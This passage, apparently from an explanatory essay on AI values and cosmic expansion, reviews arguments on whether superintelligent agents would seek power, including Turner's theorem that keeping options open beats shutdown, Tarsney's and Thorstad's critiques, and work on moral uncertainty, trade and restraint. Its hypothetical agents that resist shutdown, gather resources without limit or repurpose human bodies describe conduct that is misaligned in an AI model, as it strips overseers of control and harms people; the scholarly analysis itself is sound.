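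This makes it harder to explain how the choice could go wrong. If Maya's decision about strangers helps to create her values, it seems she cannot get it wrong by failing to match them. Yet if she were choosing between the puppies and the light machines, she would probably worry about making a terrible mistake. Carlsmith admits that he has no complete account of such choices, but he thinks they differ from picking one of two identical bales of hay, because people are not indifferent to the outcome. Baker's comparison with a judge may help. A judge can settle a question the law left open, but can still rule wrongly where the law is already clear. Maya could likewise make a mistake by refusing the gift worth 50, even if only her own decision settles what to do about the gift worth 10.

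## What follows for an agent that would spread its values across the universe?

If Maya reasons poorly about her values, she may do no more harm than misdirect one gift. An agent that could settle other galaxies would face similar questions about how to use nearly all the matter and energy within its reach. How it resolves doubts about its values that made no practical difference on one planet could then determine what happens to billions of galaxies.

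### Why most goals favour expansion

Bostrom argues that an extremely wide range of terminal values would lead a superintelligence to gather resources without limit, if it had advanced technology and no serious rivals. Matter and energy can be turned into almost anything, including paperclips, happy lives and computers. Expansion would also take few of the agent's resources, because it would have to build and launch only one successful von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself, and the copies would continue the expansion.

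Even agents with modest goals could have a reason to expand. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to defend it and calculate how best to run it. An agent that wanted just 32 paperclips could make them, count them, and keep building equipment to count them again, since each check would slightly reduce the chance of a mistake. This assumes that the extra checks sacrifice nothing else the agent cares about. Bostrom notes that an agent may gain little by expanding if others have already claimed the accessible galaxies, and that nobody fully understands how the possibility of powerful rivals changes the argument.

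Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests a general version of this claim. He treats an agent's power as the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. He then imagines an agent whose utility function comes from a random process that favours no outcome in advance, and who must choose between two situations. If one situation offers every lottery that the other offers and some more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the larger range extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the situation with the larger range, because that situation lets it get more of whatever it wants.

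Most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others, and in those cases power is a poor guide to what an agent will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two devices. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the others at 1 prefers the first device, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. Using a similar example, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose.

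He thinks the argument is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about any outcome is useful whatever an agent's utility function is. A superintelligence with no rivals and a universe to settle would be close to that case.

An agent need not pursue everything that would help it achieve its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To show that machines would take power from humanity, one must show that they would want power enough to accept the harm of taking it.

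Thorstad doubts that the existing theorems about power-seeking show this. The best known, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, is about shuffling an agent's rewards among the possible states of the world. Under most shufflings, keeping options open is at least as good as shutting down. Thorstad replies that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped is possible, but it does not follow that he could easily have been that person. The theorem also depends on how many states each option leads to. If shutdown led to a large network of harmless states in which the machine counted sheep, the same reasoning would suggest that most machines would choose shutdown.

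Thorstad's other evidence is less convincing. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused and gave moral reasons, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act. His bank example also applies less well to empty space, because settling an uninhabited galaxy, unlike robbing a bank, may have no victims. So a machine with ordinary scruples about harming people might still expand.

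### When similar values come apart

It may matter a lot which decent set of values an expanding agent has, even though people with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are worth having. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that this agreement is a poor guide to the far future, because many of these goods are means to other ends. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasant experience makes a life go well, wants people to be healthy, and so does someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants.

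Once everyone is healthy and engineers can design new minds, the two will want different things. The hedonist might fill a galaxy with beings in undifferentiated bliss who have hardly any desires, and the other might see almost nothing of value there.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two people who set off from the same place. Whatever directions they take, they are still close together after ten metres, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles.

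Social pressure also makes people's values look more alike than they are, and an agent with a galaxy to itself would not face that pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after the United States government had pressed it hard to stop and its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

In his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith extended this worry from machines to people. If we should not trust a machine to maximise its own values across the universe, we may have similar reasons not to trust another person to do so, even one who has reflected carefully. The being with the galaxy-sized brain who prefers light machines to happy puppies was once Carlsmith himself. The worry is greatest about agents that maximise a single idea of value. Someone who wanted a varied universe, and was content with a fairly good one, would be less likely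 to create something that others found worthless.

### How narrow is the target?

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how much would be lost if the future went well by ordinary standards but nobody deliberately aimed for the best possible result. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free and very happy lives, war has ended, nature has recovered and hardly any animals suffer. They ask how close this comes to a best feasible future, roughly one so good that only one possible future in ten thousand would be better.

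They measure value with gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. Extinction counts as 0 and a best feasible future as 1. If a 50-50 gamble between that future and extinction would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, then the utopia is worth less than 0.5.

Such a future might be worth less than 0.5 for reasons its inhabitants would never notice. It could be far too small, it could treat digital minds as property when they deserve rights, or its people could be wrong about what makes a life good. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that such factors may multiply, so a very low score on one would make the whole future worth little. A future that scored 0.8 on each of five factors would then be worth only about 0.33. If each score were independently and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future would be worth about 0.03.

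Scale matters most if value is linear in resources, meaning that twice as many galaxies put to the same use are twice as good. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. To come close to the best possible outcome, a civilisation would have to put nearly all of those galaxies to the best use, or something close to it.

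Many views that put a ceiling on value are demanding in another way, even though they seem more forgiving. Suppose that good and bad things count separately, that a utopia around one star gets us halfway to the ceiling, and that misery around one star takes us halfway to an equally distant floor. A civilisation around 10<sup>22</sup> stars, with misery around one of them, could then never be worth more than half as much as the best future. MacAskill and Moorhouse find only a small group of views that are easy to satisfy. These views set a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes, and subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling.

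Many people will reject the linear view's implication that a 0.001% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such views can seem fanatical. Anyone who would choose the utopia does not value the future linearly, at least by their present preferences, and so has less reason to think that staying in the solar system would lose nearly everything.

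### Would powerful agents aim at it?

A narrow target is easier to hit if people aim at it. *Convergence and Compromise* distinguishes wanting to do a particular thing one believes is best, such as helping the poor, from wanting to do whatever is best. Only someone with the second motive would change course on learning that something else was better. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most powerful people would come to have that motive and also agree on the right view.

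If moral realism is true, they expect the correct view to strike most people as strange, even alien. People might learn it and not care. If moral beliefs motivate people, people might avoid learning it, as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. This part of the argument is rather speculative, since the correct view could concern something people already care about, such as the badness of pain.

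If realism is false, agents have less reason to converge. To converge, even two people who both wanted to maximise happiness would have to agree on which experiences were best and which kinds of brain or computer produced them most efficiently. Superintelligent advisers could correct their factual errors, but people might choose advisers who shared their outlook, as politicians do.

Wealth might make people more generous, because selfish wants are easier to satisfy than the wish to help everyone. But billionaires currently give away around $50 billion a year, about 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish wants also have no natural limit, such as wanting more galaxies than a rival.

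### What to do under six views of value

How an agent should prepare for expansion depends on what there is to discover about values. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai describes six possibilities and says he is unsure which is true. They concern what agents should value, not bargains between agents. He does not apply them to expansion, but each has fairly clear consequences for it.

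There may be facts about what everyone should prefer, and most civilisations may discover them by the time they spread between galaxies. If so, paperclip maximisers would be rare, and more sophisticated minds would tend to take them over. An agent that wanted to get things right should look for these facts before building anything permanent. It would have little need to race its neighbours to distant galaxies, because they would probably use those galaxies much as it would.

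The facts might instead only partly determine what agents do. Most minds could discover them and be moved by them, but other parts of each mind would want other things. Such beings would eventually turn themselves into agents that share some moral values but also have values of their own. An expanding agent should still look for the facts, but would also have to decide how much of the universe to keep for its private projects. It would lose something if a neighbour got a galaxy first, though their shared values would make it easier to agree on a division.

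Perhaps no facts determine what everyone should value, but there are right and wrong ways to turn emotions, drives and circular preferences into a consistent set of values. There might then be a correct way for the missionary to revise her values after losing her belief in souls. An agent with confused values should learn the correct method before it launches probes with a fixed goal, or it could give them a goal that is wrong by its own standard. Other agents could use the same method and reach different results, so the agent could not rely on them to fill the universe with what it valued. Wei Dai thinks this possibility is probably closest to Yudkowsky's view.

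Even without a correct method, a person who thought for long enough might always arrive at the same values. She could reasonably call these her real values, and she should find out what they are before committing a galaxy to anything. She couldn't learn them from other people's reflection, since other people might settle on different values.

But reflection could also lead Maya to different conclusions, depending on the order in which she heard two arguments or whether she had drunk coffee first. She would then have no single answer to wait for. She could choose between her possible future selves, or divide the resources among them. A paperclip maximiser with a precise and consistent utility function would not have this problem, and could start expanding as soon as it was ready.

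Finally, there may be no normative facts at all, including facts about what is rational. There might be no decision theory that does best in every situation, and no fact that settles which does best overall. The agent could still use its existing method, but using another would not be a mistake. It could calculate expected utility to find out what one method recommends, but the calculation would not show that it ought to follow that method.

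### Choosing between two sets of values

Suppose an expanding agent is 60% sure that values A are right and 40% sure that values B are. If it builds the whole universe for one set of values, the result is worth 100 by those values and 1 by the other set. It could build the whole universe for A, give half to each, or first find out which values are right. While it finds out, 1% of the universe drifts out of reach.

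| Plan | Value if A is right | Value if B is right | Expected value | Expected value with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything for A | 100 | 1 | 60.4 | 6.4 |
| Split equally | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 7.1 |
| Learn first, then build | 99 | 99 | 99 | 9.9 |

If the agent must act at once and value is linear, it should build everything for A, because each galaxy has a 60% chance of being well used if it goes to A and a 40% chance if it goes to B. The last column takes the square root of each value before averaging, so earlier galaxies matter more than later ones. An equal split then beats building only for A, because it avoids the risk of achieving almost nothing. The best division gives about 70% of the universe to A and is worth about 7.2.

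Learning first is better than either plan, whether returns are linear or square-root. On the linear scale, it would be worth doing unless the delay lost more than 39.6% of the universe. A 1% loss would be 200 million of the 20 billion galaxies. The investigation need not be perfect, since the agent could still expect a value of about 79 if the answer were right 80% of the time.

Now suppose that there is no truth about whether A or B is right, and that 60% and 40% only describe how strongly the agent is drawn to each. Studying the question cannot improve on 60.4. If the agent waits and then builds for A, it gets 99% of that, or 59.8. If reflection leads it to adopt A 60% of the time and B the rest, the expected score by its present mixture of values is only 52. The agent would score the result at 99 by whichever values it ended up with, but, as in Maya's case, that is a gain only if reflection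 reveals its values instead of changing them. Waiting could still help the agent answer ordinary factual questions, such as which kind of computer best produces what A recommends.

An agent might not know whether there is a truth to find. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that investigation will reveal one, waiting is worth 0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × 59.8, or about 63.7, which is still better than acting at once. With these numbers, any chance above about 1.5% makes waiting the better choice.

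The table assumes that the best universe for A matters as much as the best universe for B. The utility functions don't guarantee this, because the scale and zero point of each are arbitrary. If everything B values counted ten times as much, building for B would have an expected value of 400.6 and building for A would have 64. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare several ways of putting rival views on one scale, and find that the choice can change which option is best. In this example, learning first still has the highest expected value on the new scale, at 455.4, so the case for learning is less sensitive to the choice of scale than the case for building for A.

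### Trade and threats

The problem changes if A and B belong to two different agents, each certain of its own values. They might agree on a better plan than dividing the universe in half. For example, if one cared about bliss and the other about wisdom, they could create beings who were both blissful and wise. If each agent valued the result at 80, both would prefer it to an equal split, which gives each of them 50.5.

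Agents may also want different parts of the universe. Those who want a common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way, and those who want as many happy beings as possible could have all the other galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they hoped for. If only a narrow range of possible futures is good, MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely way to reach one is for some people to aim at the good and then trade with the rest.

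Trade works badly when two agents both value resources linearly and each wants every galaxy to hold a different exact pattern. Trade can even be harder between agents whose values seem alike. If Annie and Bob both care about worship, but of different gods, no act of worship will satisfy both. Each might find it easier to trade with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gave her his resources. Bob loses whether or not he gives in. If suffering counts for more than happiness, using even a small share of resources to carry out threats could outweigh much of what trade had achieved. A few people might also gain all the power, which could exclude those with the right values from the bargaining.

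MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he now puts it at 5–10%. The new estimate is a personal judgment, not a calculation, and it depends heavily on his view that good futures are hard to reach.

### Restraint towards agents with other values

Trade protects only those who have something to offer. In *Being Nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith asks how a powerful agent should treat others when it does not need their cooperation. He notes that a strict utilitarian with enough power seems to face the same temptation as Clippy, the paperclip maximiser, to use the atoms in human bodies for something else. Human bodies are an inefficient use of atoms if the aim is to produce as much pleasure as possible.

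Carlsmith thinks decent people would build different things from Clippy, and would also give some weight to what others want, just because others want it. He does not think they should give it all the weight, since that would mean helping sadists. But the fact that someone does not want to die is a reason not to kill them, even if their values seem pointless.

Yudkowsky asked the interviewer Lex Fridman to imagine that slow-moving aliens had trapped him in a computer, and that their society had something like factory farming. Fridman agreed that he would not simply slaughter them all to escape. Carlsmith changes the example by making the aliens peaceful beings who cause no suffering and spend all their resources on paperclips. He thinks Fridman should mostly leave them alone, perhaps moving to another planet, even though he likes fun much more than paperclips.

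Carlsmith also imagines a group of humans who love paperclips. They are kind and scrupulously law-abiding, and they keep stacks of paperclip boxes in their gardens. Liberal societies would tolerate this hobby, as they tolerate stamp collecting. He then imagines that the group becomes richer and more powerful than everyone else combined, entirely through fair dealing. They respect everyone's rights and leave other people plenty of space, but they will turn most of the reachable universe into paperclips.

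Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he distinguishes it from murder or theft, which would justify forceful self-defence. No one owns the distant galaxies yet, so the dispute is more like a race between two countries to settle empty land. People who love joy and beauty may compete for the galaxies, but they would become the aggressors if they attacked the paperclip lovers to get the galaxies.

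The agent choosing between A and B should therefore leave some places out of its calculation. It might expect 60.4 from a universe built for A, but it would not be entitled to any part of that total that came from dismantling someone else's planet. Carlsmith would extend similar protection to machines. Partly out of fairness, Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on the extrapolated wishes of all humanity, not only those of its programmers. Carlsmith argues that if people already share the world with intelligent machines whose interests matter morally, fairness seems to require including those machines too.

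These boundaries have limits. Nobody may torture a child at home, and as it becomes possible to create digital minds that suffer, nobody should be allowed to torture them on a private computer either. It is also unclear what makes something someone's property, or how to divide resources between a few rich paperclip lovers and many poor staple lovers. Restraint alone also does not make a future good, because everyone could respect everyone else's rights even after love, joy and consciousness had vanished from the universe. Carlsmith therefore thinks that people who care about such things also need enough power to preserve them.

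Carlsmith addresses his argument to agents who already give some weight to what others want, and he does not claim that every rational agent would accept this ethic. Agents of similar strength have practical reasons to respect one another's boundaries, because conflict harms both sides. An agent much stronger than everyone else would have fewer of these reasons, and if it cared only about paperclips it might have none.

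### Should an agent bet on objective value?

An agent that doubts moral realism might still act as if it were true, for a reason that resembles Pascal's wager about God. If objective value exists, the agent's choices matter enormously, but if it doesn't, nothing matters and the agent loses nothing by having acted as if it did. On this reasoning, even a tiny chance of objective value should decide what the agent does with the universe.

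Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that objective value exists, in which case it would favour B. If objective value doesn't exist, the agent still cares about A. Under the wager, every outcome is worth 0 in that case, so B wins however small the chance of objective value is. But if the agent's own concerns still count in full there, building for A is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1 = 90.1, and building for B is worth only 10.9.

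In *Against the Normative Realist's Wager* (2022), Carlsmith objects to counting the stakes as zero if realism is false. He imagines a deal that pays a little money if realism is true, but burns people alive, including children, if it is false. If nothing matters without objective value, an agent that is almost certain realism is false should still accept the deal. Carlsmith thinks this is horrifying. People who became convinced that there was no objective value would still care whether children burned. Most anti-realists reject the wager's assumption that nothing is worth caring about without objective value.

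A believer in the wager could fall back on claiming that things matter more if realism is true, perhaps ten times more. In the example, B would then score 100.9 and A would score 91, so the agent should still bet on realism. But if realism were as likely to be true as false, the agent would also have to accept a version of the deal that saves one child if realism is true and lets several burn if it is false. It is hard to see what would justify that weighting to someone who cares about the children either way.

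The wager also leaves open which outcomes would be objectively valuable. If the agent has no idea, betting on realism gives it no reason to build for B instead of A. It could still investigate, but it does not need the wager to justify that, because even a small chance of finding an answer can make a short delay worthwhile.
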